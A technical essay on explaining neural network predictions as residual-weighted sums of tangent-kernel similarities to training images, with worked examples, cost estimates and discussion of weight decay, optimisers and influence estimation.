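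Biases complicate the relationship between the sum over training points and the prediction. In the model f(x) = θ₁θ₂x + b, the first term has degree 2 and the bias has degree 1. The sum counts each term as many times as its degree, which gives 2θ₁θ₂x + b. Suppose we train this model with squared error, noise variance 1 and δ = 0.5 on the points x = 1 with label 1.7 and x = 2 with label 2.8. The loss is lowest at θ₁ = θ₂ = 1 and b = 0.6, where the residuals are 0.1 and 0.2. At x* = −0.5 the output is 0.1, but the contributions are 0 and −0.4, and the offset of 0.5 makes up the difference. If this output were a logit, the model would slightly favour "yes" while the contributions added up to a "no".

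No general factor corrects this, so for a network with biases one has to compute the offset and report it next to the contributions. This requires only one forward pass, which gives f(x*), and one directional derivative along θ*, which gives J(x*)θ*.

The offset depends on the trained parameters, so it is not the baseline prediction the network would make without any training data. In a five-layer network without biases, for example, the offset is −4 times the output.

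In the experiment with handwritten 4s and 9s, Immer's network has two convolutional layers and three linear layers, with ReLUs and max pooling. Max pooling, like a ReLU, scales its output by any positive factor applied to its input. If the five layers have no biases, L is 5, so a 4 that the network misreads with a logit of 1.39 would have contributions adding up to 6.95 and an offset of −5.56. With biases, the ratio of the sum to the logit would vary from image to image. In both cases, the offset is a single number for each test image, so it does not change the ranking of the training images. Claims about shares, such as that one training image supplies a third of the logit, are still invalid. With biases, the sum can even have the wrong sign.

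### A worked example with three points

A one-parameter model with yes/no labels and no offset shows the whole calculation. Let f(x) = θx with δ = 1, and let the training points be x = 1 with label yes, x = −1 with label no, and x = 0.5 with label no. The third point conflicts with the first because a positive θ makes both outputs positive. The Jacobian is x, so the kernel is κ(x, x') = xx'.

The stationarity condition is θ = Σ_i r_i x_i. Its right-hand side depends on θ through the predicted probabilities, so the equation has no closed-form solution, but a few numerical steps give θ ≈ 0.483. The table shows the fitted values and the contributions at x* = 2, calculated from unrounded values.

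| Training point | Label | Predicted probability of yes | Residual r_i | κ(2, x_i) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 0.618 | 0.382 | 2 | 0.763 |
| −1 | no | 0.382 | −0.382 | −2 | 0.763 |
| 0.5 | no | 0.560 | −0.560 | 1 | −0.560 |

The contributions add up to 0.966, which equals the output at x* = 2 (2 × 0.483). The predicted probability of yes is about 0.72.

The point at −1 has the label no, but it supports a yes at x* = 2 because its residual and kernel value are both negative, which makes their product positive. Training on it raises θ, which raises the output for positive inputs. The point at 0.5 has the largest residual because the model misclassifies it. It counts against a yes, but it contributes less than either of the other points because its kernel value is half as large in magnitude.

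The Gaussian process calculation gives the same numbers. The three labels become targets of 2.10, −2.10 and −2.03, with noise variances of 4.24, 4.24 and 4.06. Solving the regression gives weights of 0.382, −0.382 and −0.560.

### Other weights that give the same function

Weights other than the residuals can also produce the right total if the Jacobians of some training points are linearly dependent, meaning that Σ_i c_i J(x_i) = 0 for some numbers c_i that are not all zero. Adding c_i to the weight of each x_i then leaves the sum unchanged at every input. Such c_i exist exactly when the columns of the kernel matrix K are linearly dependent.

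The model has one parameter and three training points, so many sets of weights a_i reproduce it. The only requirement is that Σ_i a_i x_i = 0.483. The table gives four such sets and the contributions they imply at x* = 2.

| Choice of weights | Point 1 (yes) | Point −1 (no) | Point 0.5 (no) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residuals | 0.763 | 0.763 | −0.560 |
| Smallest sum of squared weights | 0.429 | 0.429 | 0.107 |
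| All weight on the point at 1 | 0.966 | 0 | 0 |
| All weight on the point at 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.966 |

Each row adds up to 0.966, apart from rounding, and gives f(x) = 0.483x everywhere. The four rows therefore give identical predictions but very different explanations. The point at 0.5 opposes the yes prediction under the residuals but supports it under the smallest weights, which a program returns if it fits the outputs with a pseudo-inverse of K.

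The representer theorem guarantees that some weighted sum exists, but it does not determine how much credit each example should get. The best reason for using the residuals as weights is that r_i J(x_i)ᵀ is the pull that example i exerts on the parameters at θ*, where all the pulls together balance the weight decay. Residuals also sensibly give equal weights to two copies of an image with the same label. The noise term in the Gaussian process leads to the same weights by turning K into an invertible matrix. None of this implies that removing an example would change the output by the amount of its contribution.

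The columns of K must be linearly dependent when a network with one output has more training examples than parameters. Immer's network has 4,587 parameters and 3,000 training images, so its columns could be independent. Near-dependence is harder to avoid, because two almost identical images of a 9 have almost identical Jacobians, so moving weight from one to the other hardly changes the function.

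This redundancy is useful for prediction. The thesis chapter *Sparsity in Gaussian Processes* notes that the usual formulas need all the data, and looks for a solution that expresses the prediction through a subset of the examples. A subset also makes the explanation shorter. However, the weights are no longer the residuals, and an image may have a weight of zero simply because a similar image carries the weight instead.

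### When training does not end at a stationary point

If training stops where the gradient of the loss is g instead of zero, the same three steps leave an extra term:

f(x*) = offset + Σ_i r_i κ(x*, x_i) + J(x*)g/δ

In the three-point example, suppose training stops at θ = 0.3, where the gradient is −0.282. The output at x* = 2 is 0.6. The contributions are 0.851, 0.851 and −0.537, which add up to 1.165, almost twice the output. Adding the extra term of −0.565 gives the correct output. Because the gradient is divided by δ, weaker weight decay makes the error larger. With δ = 0.01, the gradient has to be a hundred times smaller than with δ = 1 to leave the same error.

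A network can reach high training accuracy before the gradient is this small. Pracher and colleagues study grokking, in which a network fits its training labels early but only much later predicts new examples well. For networks trained with squared error and weight decay, their theory predicts that the kernel keeps changing after the labels fit, on a timescale of 1/(ηλ) updates, where η is the learning rate and λ the weight-decay factor. With η = 0.001 and λ = 0.01, that is 100,000 updates. They trained small networks to add numbers modulo a prime over an 84-by-90 grid of learning rates and weight-decay factors, and the delay before generalisation followed the predicted scaling. Contributions computed as soon as training accuracy levels off may therefore use residuals and kernel values that are still changing.

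The error, which is the difference between J(x*)θ and the sum of the contributions, is exactly J(x*)g/δ, so anyone who computes the offset can check stationarity at the same time. Refitting the linearised model removes the error, but the contributions then explain the predictions of a slightly different model.

Without weight decay, the derivation breaks down completely. The kernel would require dividing by zero, and the stationarity condition becomes Σ_i r_i J(x_i)ᵀ = 0. If we use the neural tangent kernel instead, which has no factor 1/δ, the contributions cancel at every input. The three-point model without weight decay settles at θ ≈ 1.573, with an output of about 3.15 at x* = 2. The contributions there are 0.344, 0.344 and −0.687, which add up to zero apart from rounding. Other datasets fare no better:

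- If a yes/no model can separate the classes perfectly, the loss typically has no minimum at all. The parameters keep growing and the residuals shrink towards zero.
- If a model with squared error fits every label exactly, all the residuals are zero, and so are all the contributions.

In such cases, one can still write the output as a sum over training points by adding up terms along the whole course of training. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) does this for the expected output of stochastic gradient descent, with an error on the order of the learning rate.

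The optimiser matters mainly through how it applies weight decay. Adam, a standard optimiser, divides each parameter's step by the recent typical size of that parameter's gradient. If weight decay is part of the gradient, the rescaled step is zero only where the gradient of the full loss is zero, so the rescaling does not change the stationary points. Khan and colleagues make the same argument for their own optimiser, which rescales the gradient by a curvature matrix.

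AdamW, a widely used variant, decouples the two. It rescales the gradient of the data term but applies the weight decay at full strength. With a loss averaged over N examples, its steps balance where

Nλ s_j θ_j = Σ_i r_i J_j(x_i)

Here J_j is the derivative with respect to parameter j, and s_j is the typical size of that parameter's gradient (plus a tiny constant that prevents division by zero). Each parameter effectively has its own weight-decay strength, δ_j = Nλs_j. The sum over training points still equals J(x*)θ* only if the kernel divides each product of derivatives by δ_j instead of by a common δ. A kernel with a single δ gives the wrong total and can rank the images differently.

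AdamW can even remove almost all of the effect of weight decay. If every step uses all the training data, then at rest s_j is about the size of the current gradient. The rescaled gradient therefore stays close to 1 until the gradient itself has almost vanished, so it outweighs the decay. With λ = 0.1, the balance point of the three-point model is practically 1.573, the same as without weight decay, so the contributions cancel.

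Two common training practices require smaller corrections. Training code often exempts biases from weight decay, in which case their derivatives must be left out of the kernel and their share of J(x*)θ* moved to the offset. Data augmentation replaces each image with many shifted or rotated copies, each with its own residual and Jacobian, so the image's contribution is an average over its copies.

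Normalisation layers are a more serious obstacle. Such a layer rescales its inputs to a fixed size, so doubling the weights just before it leaves the output essentially unchanged. This means that for every training example, the derivatives of the output with respect to those weights, multiplied by the weights, add up to zero. But at a stationary point, the same products, weighted by the residuals and summed over the examples, must equal δ times the squared norm of the weights. Both can be true only if the weights are zero. A network with weight decay on these weights therefore has no useful stationary point, however long it trains, and the sum needs the extra term.

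### Networks that learn features in the infinite-width limit

The derivation takes θ* as given, so it doesn't establish whether training reaches such a point or whether a second run from another random start would produce the same kernel. Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025) answer both questions for certain infinitely wide networks in *Adaptive kernel predictors from feature-learning infinite limits of neural networks*. In the older infinite-width theory, the kernel stays at its initial value. Lauditi et al. scale the network's output differently, so that the features keep changing during training even at infinite width. They find that the trained network is still a kernel predictor, but with a kernel that depends on the training data.

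For training with weight decay, they consider networks whose output scales as a fixed power L of the parameters. The output at input x changes over time as

df(x)/dt = Σ_i r_i J(x)J(x_i)ᵀ − λL f(x)

Setting the left-hand side to zero gives the output as a sum over training points divided by λL. This is the sum from the start of the section, with the correction for homogeneous networks included. For squared error, it gives the same kernel regression, but with the noise term multiplied by L.

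In a second limit, training includes random noise, so the final parameters are a draw from a Bayesian posterior. The kernel in this limit compares only the activations in the last hidden layer. The factor L disappears because the output is linear in the last layer's weights. So even in the infinite limit, the kernel used to explain a network depends on how the network was trained, and the two kernels can give the same training image different contributions.

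Lauditi and colleagues tested the theory on a two-layer network with 5,000 hidden units and 300 training images from two CIFAR-10 classes. The network's predictions on test images closely matched kernel regression with the adapted kernel only with weight decay. This is because the random initial parameters affect the network's function, and weight decay makes this effect shrink exponentially. In wide networks whose features stay fixed, by contrast, *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification* finds that the trained output at a test point still depends on the random initial function.

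The adapted kernel also predicted better than the fixed kernels once there were enough training images, with a lower test loss in separating aeroplanes from cars. With few images, the learned features could overfit.

This result is most useful for explanations because the limiting kernel is not random, so any given pair of images would have the same similarity in two training runs on the same data. At finite width, the kernel varies between runs, and this variation shrinks as one over the square root of the width. Immer's network is small, so a second run could plausibly reorder its lists of similar images. Lauditi and colleagues acknowledge that there is no complete theory of when a network's final kernel reproduces its function.

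*Learning the Geometry of Materials Space with Trained Neural Tangent Kernels* (2026) takes the kernel of a trained finite network and uses it for kernel regression on the training labels. In two comparisons, the regression's error was only about 6% higher than the network's. With the kernel from before training, the error was more than ten times the network's in one comparison and more than four times in the other. The trained kernel's similarities therefore seem to contain most of what the network learned. But the regression fits new weights to the labels, so its accuracy supports the trained kernel and is little evidence that the residuals work as importance weights.

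## What the importance weights measure

At a stationary point, the importance weight of a training image is its residual, so it measures how far the network still is from fitting that image's label when training ends. This is easy to confuse with how much the image matters to the network. The two often agree, but they differ for some ordinary kinds of training image.

### Label minus predicted mean

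Squared error, cross-entropy and the usual loss for counts all come from exponential-family likelihoods, which have the form

p(y | f) = h(y) exp(yf − A(f))

Here h(y) does not involve the output f, and A(f) is whatever makes the probabilities add up to one. The slope of the log likelihood with respect to f is y − A'(f). Because the probabilities add up to one at every f, their slopes add up to zero:

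Σ_y p(y | f)(y − A'(f)) = 0

So A'(f) is the mean of y, and the residual is the label minus the predicted mean. Differentiating again shows that the curvature A''(f) is the model's predicted variance for the label. Immer states both results as a lemma. With Gaussian noise, the exponent has an extra factor of 1/σ², which carries over to both derivatives.

| Likelihood | Predicted mean | Weight | Curvature | Example |
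|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | f | (y − f)/σ² | 1/σ² | Label 3, output 2.5, σ² = 0.25: weight 2, curvature 4 |
| Yes/no (Bernoulli) | p = 1/(1 + e^(−f)) | y − p | p(1 − p) | Label 1, output −1, so p = 0.27: weight 0.73, curvature 0.20 |
| Multi-class (categorical) | A list p of class probabilities | y − p, one entry per class | The matrix diag(p) − ppᵀ | Label "4", p = (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) for 4, 7 and 9: weight (0.4, −0.1, −0.3) |
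| Counts (Poisson) | e^f | y − e^f | e^f | Label 7, predicted mean 4: weight 3, curvature 4 |

In the multi-class row, y is a list with a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. The curvature matrix for that example has 0.24, 0.09 and 0.21 on its diagonal, the values of p(1 − p) for each class.

The weight for a yes/no label always lies between −1 and 1. Gaussian and Poisson weights have no such limit, and a large weight doesn't necessarily mean the label is surprising. Suppose a network for counts predicts 100 where the label is 110, and 1 where the label is 4. The weights are 10 and 3. But the standard deviation of a Poisson count is the square root of its mean, so the first label is one standard deviation from its prediction and the second is three.

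The weight also depends on which quantity is treated as the network's output. In the Poisson row, the output is the logarithm of the predicted mean. If the network produced the mean μ directly, the slope of the log likelihood would be (y − μ)/μ, and the same two examples would have weights of 0.1 and 3, which reverses their order. The Jacobians change by the inverse factor, so each example's contribution to the log-likelihood gradient, r_i J(x_i)ᵀ, stays the same, and only its split between weight and similarity changes. This issue rarely comes up for yes/no labels, where the logit is the standard output, but it is a reason not to read too much into a weight without its kernel value.

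### Signs and classes

For yes/no labels, the sign of the weight repeats the label. Every 9 (label 1) has a positive weight and every 4 (label 0) has a negative one, however well the network classifies them. Only the size of the weight adds information, and it equals one minus the probability of the correct label. For continuous labels, the sign also adds information.

With several classes, each training image has a list of weights that add up to zero. The weight for the correct class is positive, and the weight for every other class is minus the probability the network gives that class. The image of a 4 in the table therefore pulls the logit for "4" up and the logit for "9" down, and pulls the logit for "7" down only slightly. The whole image can also be given a single weight, equal to one minus the probability of the correct class. For this image, that weight is 0.4.

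Suppose the kernel table between this 4 and some test image has 5 in each diagonal entry and 0 elsewhere. (In a real network the classes share layers, so the off-diagonal entries are generally not zero.) The 4 then contributes 2 to the test image's logit for "4", −0.5 to "7" and −1.5 to "9". Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the class probabilities unchanged, so it is usually better to explain the difference between two logits. If the network preferred "9" to "4", for example, this training image reduced the "9" logit's lead over the "4" logit by 3.5.

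### Which examples get the weight

For a yes/no label, the margin m is the output with its sign flipped when the label is 0, so a positive m means a correct classification. The size of the weight is 1/(1 + e^m). It is 0.5 on the decision boundary, falls to 0.12 at a margin of 2 and 0.007 at a margin of 5, and approaches 1 for an image that the network misclassifies with high confidence. The top of a list sorted by weight size should therefore contain borderline and ambiguous images, along with mislabelled ones that the network has not fit.

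Immer found that, among 3,000 training images of 4s and 9s, those with the largest weights are 4s that look like 9s and 9s that look like 4s, while those with weights near zero are easily distinguished digits. No weight exceeds 0.2 in size. Immer attributes this to the network classifying every training image correctly, but that alone only guarantees weights below 0.5. A limit of 0.2 means that the network assigns the correct label of every training image a probability of at least 0.8, so it classifies even the "boundary points" with the largest weights fairly confidently.

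Class sizes also affect the weights. If the network's last step adds a bias that is exempt from weight decay, the gradient with respect to that bias can be zero only if the importance weights sum to zero, so the 9s and the 4s must have equal total weight, ignoring sign. With 1,000 images of 9s and 100 of 4s, the average 4 then has ten times the weight of the average 9. A list of high-weight images from unbalanced data can therefore contain many images from the rare class, even if those images are clear.

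### Support vectors

Support vector machines, a family of kernel classifiers, take the idea of borderline examples further. Sollich, in *Probabilistic methods for Support Vector Machines*, interprets such a machine's solution as the most probable function under a Gaussian process prior, which makes it easy to set beside the network's sum over training points. Both are sums of weights times kernel values. They differ in the loss. A support vector machine uses the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − m), which is exactly zero once the margin is above 1. (The hinge loss does not come from an exponential-family likelihood, so its slope is not a label minus a mean.)

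| Margin m | Size of weight, cross-entropy | Size of weight, hinge loss |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.95 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.29 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.002 | 0 |

Examples with nonzero weight are the support vectors. An example with a margin of exactly 1 can have any weight from 0 to 1, because the hinge loss has a kink there. The rest of the data determine the value.

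If an example has zero weight in a support vector machine with a fixed kernel, deleting it and retraining gives exactly the same function, so an explanation that lists only the support vectors leaves nothing out. In a network trained with cross-entropy, no example has a weight of exactly zero, and the small weights can add up. If 20 images have weights of 0.2 and 2,900 have weights of 0.002, the 20 add up to 4 and the 2,900 to 5.8, so an explanation that shows only the 20 omits more than half of the total weight. A network's kernel also depends on the training data, so even an image with a negligible weight may have helped shape the features the network uses to compare images.

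### A network that fits every label

When a network fits its training labels almost perfectly, all the importance weights approach zero, but the contributions still have to add up to the same total. Larger kernel values compensate for the smaller weights, because the kernel contains the factor 1/δ and such close fits usually go with weak weight decay, meaning a small δ.

The simplest example is the model f(x) = θx with one training point, x = 1, labeled yes. The offset is zero, so this point contributes the whole output at x = 1.

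| δ | Weight | κ(1, 1) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.401 | 1 | 0.40 |
| 0.01 | 0.0336 | 100 | 3.36 |
| 0.0001 | 0.000723 | 10,000 | 7.23 |

The weight falls by a factor of more than 500 while the contribution grows eighteenfold. So a weight of 0.03 can't be called large or small on its own, and it makes little sense to compare weights between networks with different weight decay. Ratios between weights within one network are still meaningful, but they become extreme. When the weights are small, each is close to e^(−m), so an example with a margin of 14 has about a thousandth of the weight of one with a margin of 7. As a model with fixed features fits the training data more closely, all margins grow roughly in proportion, and nearly all the weight ends up on the examples closest to the boundary. The cross-entropy weights then closely resemble those of a support vector machine.

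Rounding can also turn small weights into 0. In single-precision arithmetic, a probability rounds to exactly 1 once the output passes about 18, so subtracting it from the label leaves nothing, and dividing by a tiny δ cannot recover the lost value. Computing 1/(1 + e^m) directly avoids the problem.

Whether a network gets into this regime depends on the choice of δ. Immer trained small networks on 150 points from two interleaved half-moons, a standard toy problem with two classes, for values of δ from 0.01 to 100. With weak weight decay, the networks fitted the noise in the labels with an overly complicated boundary. The log likelihood of the training labels approached zero, which is possible only if every residual does too. Immer preferred δ = 0.13, which maximised an estimate of the marginal likelihood, the probability of the training labels averaged over the prior on the parameters. Values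 in a similar range also did best on test data. A value of δ that prevents overfitting also helps with explanations, because it leaves residuals large enough to compare.

It is in tension with the Gauss-Newton approximation, though, which is most accurate when the residuals are close to zero. The importance weights may therefore be hardest to use for the networks whose Gaussian process gives the most reliable uncertainties.

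### Duplicated examples

Suppose a Gaussian process has a single training point with label 2, kernel value 1 with itself and noise variance 0.5. The point's weight is 2/1.5, or 1.33. If the training set contains n identical copies of the point, each has weight 2/(n + 0.5).

| Copies | Weight of each | Total weight | Prediction at the point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 1.60 | 1.60 |
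| 10 | 0.19 | 1.90 | 1.90 |

More near-identical copies of a training image provide more evidence for its label, so the prediction moves closer to that label. But each copy becomes easier to fit, so its weight drops, and in a ranking of single examples it would rank below points that appear only once. Grouping near-identical images and adding up their contributions fixes this, and requires no approximation because the contributions are already summed over training points. *The Memory Perturbation Equation* (Nickl, Xu and colleagues, 2023) also uses addition to estimate the effect of removing a group of examples, but it adds changes to the parameters of a distribution, so the resulting changes in the predictions need not be additive.

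When copies of the same example have conflicting labels, their contributions can cancel even if their individual weights are large. Suppose the training set contains ten copies of an ambiguous digit, seven labelled 9 and three labelled 4. A network that gives the digit a 0.7 probability of being a 9 fits these labels as well as any model could. The seven copies labelled 9 then have weights of 0.3, and the three labelled 4 have weights of −0.7. All ten have the same kernel value with any test image, so their contributions sum to zero (7 × 0.3 = 3 × 0.7). The three copies labelled 4 could still easily top a list sorted by the magnitude of the weights, and the list would not show that the group as a whole contributes nothing.

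### A memorised mislabelled image

A 4 mislabelled as a 9 has a weight close to 1 only while the network still classifies it as a 4. A large network with weak weight decay may simply memorise the label. If it gives the image a probability of 0.98 of being a 9, the weight falls to 0.02, the same as for a fairly easy, correctly labelled 9. The network must have learned the wrong labels of any mislabelled digits among Immer's 3,000 images, because no weight there exceeds 0.2.

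The network can still depend heavily on such an image. The arithmetic is simplest for a Gaussian process with squared error and noise variance 1. Suppose the other training points predict −1 at the mislabelled image, its label is 1, and the predictive variance there, given only the other points, is 99. Including the image moves the prediction to 0.98 and leaves a residual of 0.02. Removing it would return the prediction to −1. Nickl and colleagues note that, in linear regression, removing an example changes its own prediction by its error times this variance. The residual is therefore only one factor in the change, which here is 0.02 × 99 = 1.98.

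An image with a low weight can still be mislabelled or make a large contribution to a prediction, because an isolated image can have a very large kernel value with itself and with any test image like it. In this example, the weight is small because the model could easily fit the point.

### A typical example that no longer has much weight

An ordinary, clearly written 9 presents a similar problem. Before training, a network with an output near 0 gives every image a probability of about 0.5, so every weight is about 0.5 in size and typical 9s affect the parameters as strongly as unusual ones. Because there are many typical 9s and they change the parameters in similar directions, the network learns from them quickly. By the end of training, their weights may be 0.001. The residual at θ* doesn't reflect their earlier updates, even though those updates helped form the Jacobians that now serve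 as features.

The small weight of a typical example can be defended when there are many others like it, because removing any one of a thousand similar 9s would change very little. It is harder to defend when the typical examples form a small group with no substitute elsewhere in the data.

Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, trained a classifier to separate photographs of frogs from a second class of aeroplane photographs and handwritten zeros. The training set had 10,000 photographs and only 150 zeros. When the classifier puts a new handwritten zero in the second class, the 150 training zeros are the obvious explanation, since nothing else in the data looks like one. Over 30 trials, existing influence estimators consistently failed to rank those zeros highly. Hammoudeh and Lowd attribute this failure to what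 they call a low-loss penalty. The estimators multiply by the gradient of each training example's loss, which is small for any example that the network predicts confidently.

This criticism applies directly to importance weights because the residual is one factor of that gradient. One of the estimators the paper criticises multiplies the slope of the loss by a similarity between last-layer features, which is the same structure as a contribution.

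The proposed remedy, which Hammoudeh and Lowd also cover in their survey, replaces every gradient with a vector of length one in the same direction. With a single output, this removes the size of the residual and keeps only its sign and the angle between the two Jacobians. In the experiment with the zeros, ignoring how well the network fitted each example improved the ranking by up to 25 times, as measured by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when the right images come first. The task is artificial and was designed to expose the penalty, but small groups of easy examples are common enough in real data. For example, a hospital's scans might include a few from an unusual machine that are all easy to classify.

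### Residual or curvature

Curvature is another way to score training examples. *Continual Deep Learning by Functional Regularisation of Memorable Past* (Pan, Swaroop and colleagues, 2020) uses it for continual learning, where a network learns several tasks in sequence and tends to forget the earlier ones. The method stores a few examples from each old task and penalises changes to the network's outputs on them. To choose the examples, it converts the network to a Gaussian process by the 2019 construction and keeps the images with the largest curvature, which the paper calls the memorable past.

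Each target in the Gaussian process regression has noise variance 1/Λ_i, where Λ_i is the curvature, so the images with the largest curvature constrain the solution most. The importance weight also contains the curvature, because the residual equals the curvature times the distance from the output to the target. An example with high curvature strongly resists changes to the output, but its current pull, which the residual measures, can still be small if the output is close to the target.

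For yes/no labels the two scores are closely related. Let q = |y − p| be the size of the residual. Because p is either q or 1 − q, the curvature is

p(1 − p) = q(1 − q)

This rises with q up to 0.5 and then falls again.

| Probability of the correct label | Size of residual | Curvature |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

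The residual and the curvature rank the training images in the same order as long as the network classifies every image correctly. It does so for Immer's 4s and 9s, so sorting them by curvature would put the same boundary digits first. The two scores disagree when the network confidently predicts a different label from the given one. A mislabelled 4 with a probability of 0.01 for its given label ranks at the top by residual but at the bottom by curvature, level with the easiest images, because the curvature is computed without the label.

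This is probably an advantage for Pan and colleagues, because they want to preserve what the network does, and a label it never fitted doesn't help with that. Their results show that boundary examples are worth storing when there is room for only a few. On a sequence of six tasks made from the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 photographs, average accuracy with ten stored examples was 70%, against 45% for a random choice. With 200 examples per task on MNIST digits with shuffled pixels, the difference was only 0.3 percentage points (94.9% against 94.6%). They compared their selection with random images, so we can't tell from the experiment whether selecting by the residual would have worked as well.

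The scores have less in common outside yes/no problems. With squared error and constant noise, the curvature is the same for every example, so it cannot rank them. For counts, the curvature is the predicted mean, so examples with higher predicted counts score higher regardless of fit. With several classes, the scores can order images differently even when the network classifies them all correctly. For example, if two images each have a probability of 0.6 on the correct class, the residual for that class is 0.4 in both. If the first has the remaining 0.4 on a single rival class and the second has 0.05 on each of eight rivals, the diagonal of the curvature matrix sums to 0.48 for the first and 0.62 for the second.

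## The kernel as a measure of similarity, and the test on handwritten digits

A training image has the same importance weight for every test image, so anything specific to one prediction must come from the kernel. The kernel compares two images by their Jacobians, and its measure of similarity can differ from a person's judgment.

### What aligned Jacobians mean

Suppose we want to raise the network's output at an input x by a small amount ε. To first order, the smallest parameter change that does this is a step along the Jacobian, εJ(x)ᵀ/‖J(x)‖². The same step changes the output at another input x' by

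ε J(x')J(x)ᵀ/‖J(x)‖² = ε κ(x, x')/κ(x, x)

*Input Similarity from the Neural Network Perspective* (Charpiat, Girard and colleagues, 2021) defines similarity by this side effect. If J(x) and J(x') point in the same direction, every small parameter change that moves one output also moves the other. If they are at right angles, the step for x leaves the output at x' unchanged. If they point in opposite directions, the similarity is negative, and raising one output lowers the other. Charpiat and colleagues very rarely found negative similarities in practice.

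In a fully connected layer, the derivative of the output with respect to a weight is the activation that the weight multiplies, times the sensitivity of the output to the unit that the weight feeds. Before the division by δ, the layer therefore adds to the kernel the inner product of the two images' activations times the inner product of their sensitivities. If the activations have an inner product of 6 and the sensitivities have an inner product of −0.5, the layer adds −3. So two images can produce nearly the same activations in a layer and still count as dissimilar, because those activations affect the two outputs differently. The kernel adds up these terms over all layers, so, as *Neural Random Projection* (2020) points out, nobody has to choose which hidden layer to compare.

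A convolutional layer applies the same weights at many positions in the image, so its Jacobian sums the derivatives over those positions. Charpiat and colleagues note that similarity then depends only on spatial averages of the activations, weighted by sensitivity. Two digits can therefore be similar under a convolutional layer even if their matching strokes are in different places.

The evidence that people would recognise these similarities is thin. Charpiat and colleagues trained networks to align satellite photographs with maps of buildings. For a suburban patch with sparse houses, the most similar patches usually had the same types of buildings and vegetation, but some matches had no obvious reason. For a structured residential area, comparing Jacobians produced similar areas, while comparing activations in a standard pre-trained network produced matches that made no sense. These results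 cover only a few illustrative patches. Matches with no obvious reason are also hard to interpret, because the measure may be flawed or it may correctly reflect a network that doesn't use the features people notice.

### Direction and length

The kernel mixes the angle between two Jacobians with their lengths:

κ(x, x') = ‖J(x)‖ ‖J(x')‖ cos(angle)/δ

An input with a long Jacobian therefore looks similar to many others. In a ReLU network without biases, doubling the brightness of an image doubles its Jacobian, and so doubles its kernel value with every other image. The two-parameter network from earlier has κ(x, x') = 4xx' for positive inputs. The kernel value of x = 1 is 4 with itself and 12 with x = 3, so by this measure 1 is more similar to 3 than to itself. The side effects are also asymmetric. A step that raises the output at 1 by 0.1 raises the output at 3 by 0.3, but a step that raises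 the output at 3 by 0.1 raises the output at 1 by only 0.033.

Dividing the kernel by the lengths of both Jacobians gives their cosine, which lies between −1 and 1 and equals 1 for an input compared with itself. Charpiat and colleagues prefer the cosine as a measure of similarity in the usual sense. For networks that end in a linear layer, they prove that two inputs with a cosine of 1 have the same output. The result relies on that layer having a bias. The derivative with respect to the bias is 1 for every input, so Jacobians that point in the same direction must also have the same length. The two-parameter network has no bias, and its inputs 1 and 3 have a cosine of 1 but different outputs, 1 and 3.

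The raw inner product is the right choice for dividing up a prediction, though, because contributions computed from cosines no longer add up to J(x*)θ*. Cosines also ignore the Jacobian's length, which matters because, with equal residuals, a training image whose Jacobian is twice as long has twice the effect on the parameters. The cosine is more useful for finding training images that resemble the test image, so it makes sense to show it next to the contribution.

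### Several classes

With K classes, the Jacobian has one row per logit and the kernel value becomes a K × K table. The entry in row c and column c' is the inner product of row c of the Jacobian at the test image and row c' of the Jacobian at the training image, divided by δ. If the last layer is linear, each logit has its own weights there, so that layer contributes only to the diagonal entries. The off-diagonal entries come only from the earlier layers, which all the logits share.

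These entries can change an explanation considerably. In the earlier example, a training image of a 4 had weights of 0.4 for "4", −0.1 for "7" and −0.3 for "9". With 5 in each diagonal entry and 0 elsewhere, the image raised the lead of "4" over "9" by 3.5. If the two entries linking "4" and "9" are instead 2, because both logits depend on the same strokes, the contribution to "4" falls from 2 to 1.4 and the contribution to "9" rises from −1.5 to −0.7, so the image raises the lead by only 2.1.

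To plot similarities, Khan and colleagues reduce the table to one number by adding up its diagonal. For 300 MNIST digits and a small convolutional network, their plot shows clear correlations between digits of the same class. Charpiat and colleagues first normalise the table so that each image's table with itself is the identity matrix, and then average the diagonal. These summaries are fine for a plot but not for an explanation. In the example, the diagonal sum is 15 with or without the link between "4" and "9", so it cannot show that link.

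### The procedure

For a yes/no label, the whole method takes seven steps:

1. Train the network with weight decay δ until the gradient of the full loss is close to zero.
2. Run every training image through the network and store its residual r_i.
3. Compute the Jacobian J(x_i) of every training image, with a backward pass that starts from the output instead of the loss.
4. Compute J(x*) for the test image, and from it the kernel values κ(x*, x_i) = J(x*)J(x_i)ᵀ/δ.
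5. Multiply each kernel value by the training image's residual to get its contribution.
6. Sort the training images by the absolute value of the contribution, and keep the signs.
7. Report the offset f(x*) − J(x*)θ*, and the difference between J(x*)θ* and the sum of all the contributions, which is zero at an exact stationary point.

Charpiat and colleagues would object to the fifth step. They keep the loss out of their similarity because, when labels are noisy, the residuals at the end of training mostly reflect noise that the network could not fit. The objection is fair if the aim is to find similar images. But a kernel value alone doesn't show whether a training image raises or lowers the output, and without the residuals, the kernel values can't be summed to account for any part of the output.

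With several classes, the third step can use one backward pass per training image instead of K. That pass computes the gradient of the image's log likelihood, which equals the sum of the rows of its Jacobian, each multiplied by the matching residual. The training image's contribution is the inner product of this gradient with the test image's Jacobian, divided by δ. The drawback is that this doesn't give the weight and the similarity separately.

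### What it costs

The table gives the computing resources needed for N training images, P parameters and K classes. The last column uses the 3,000 images, 4,587 parameters and single output of Immer's network.

| Step | Work | Numbers to store | In Immer's experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residuals | N forward passes | NK | 3,000 numbers |
| Jacobians | NK backward passes | NKP | 13.8 million numbers, about 55 MB |
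| Kernel values for one test image | NK²P multiplications | NK² | 13.8 million multiplications |

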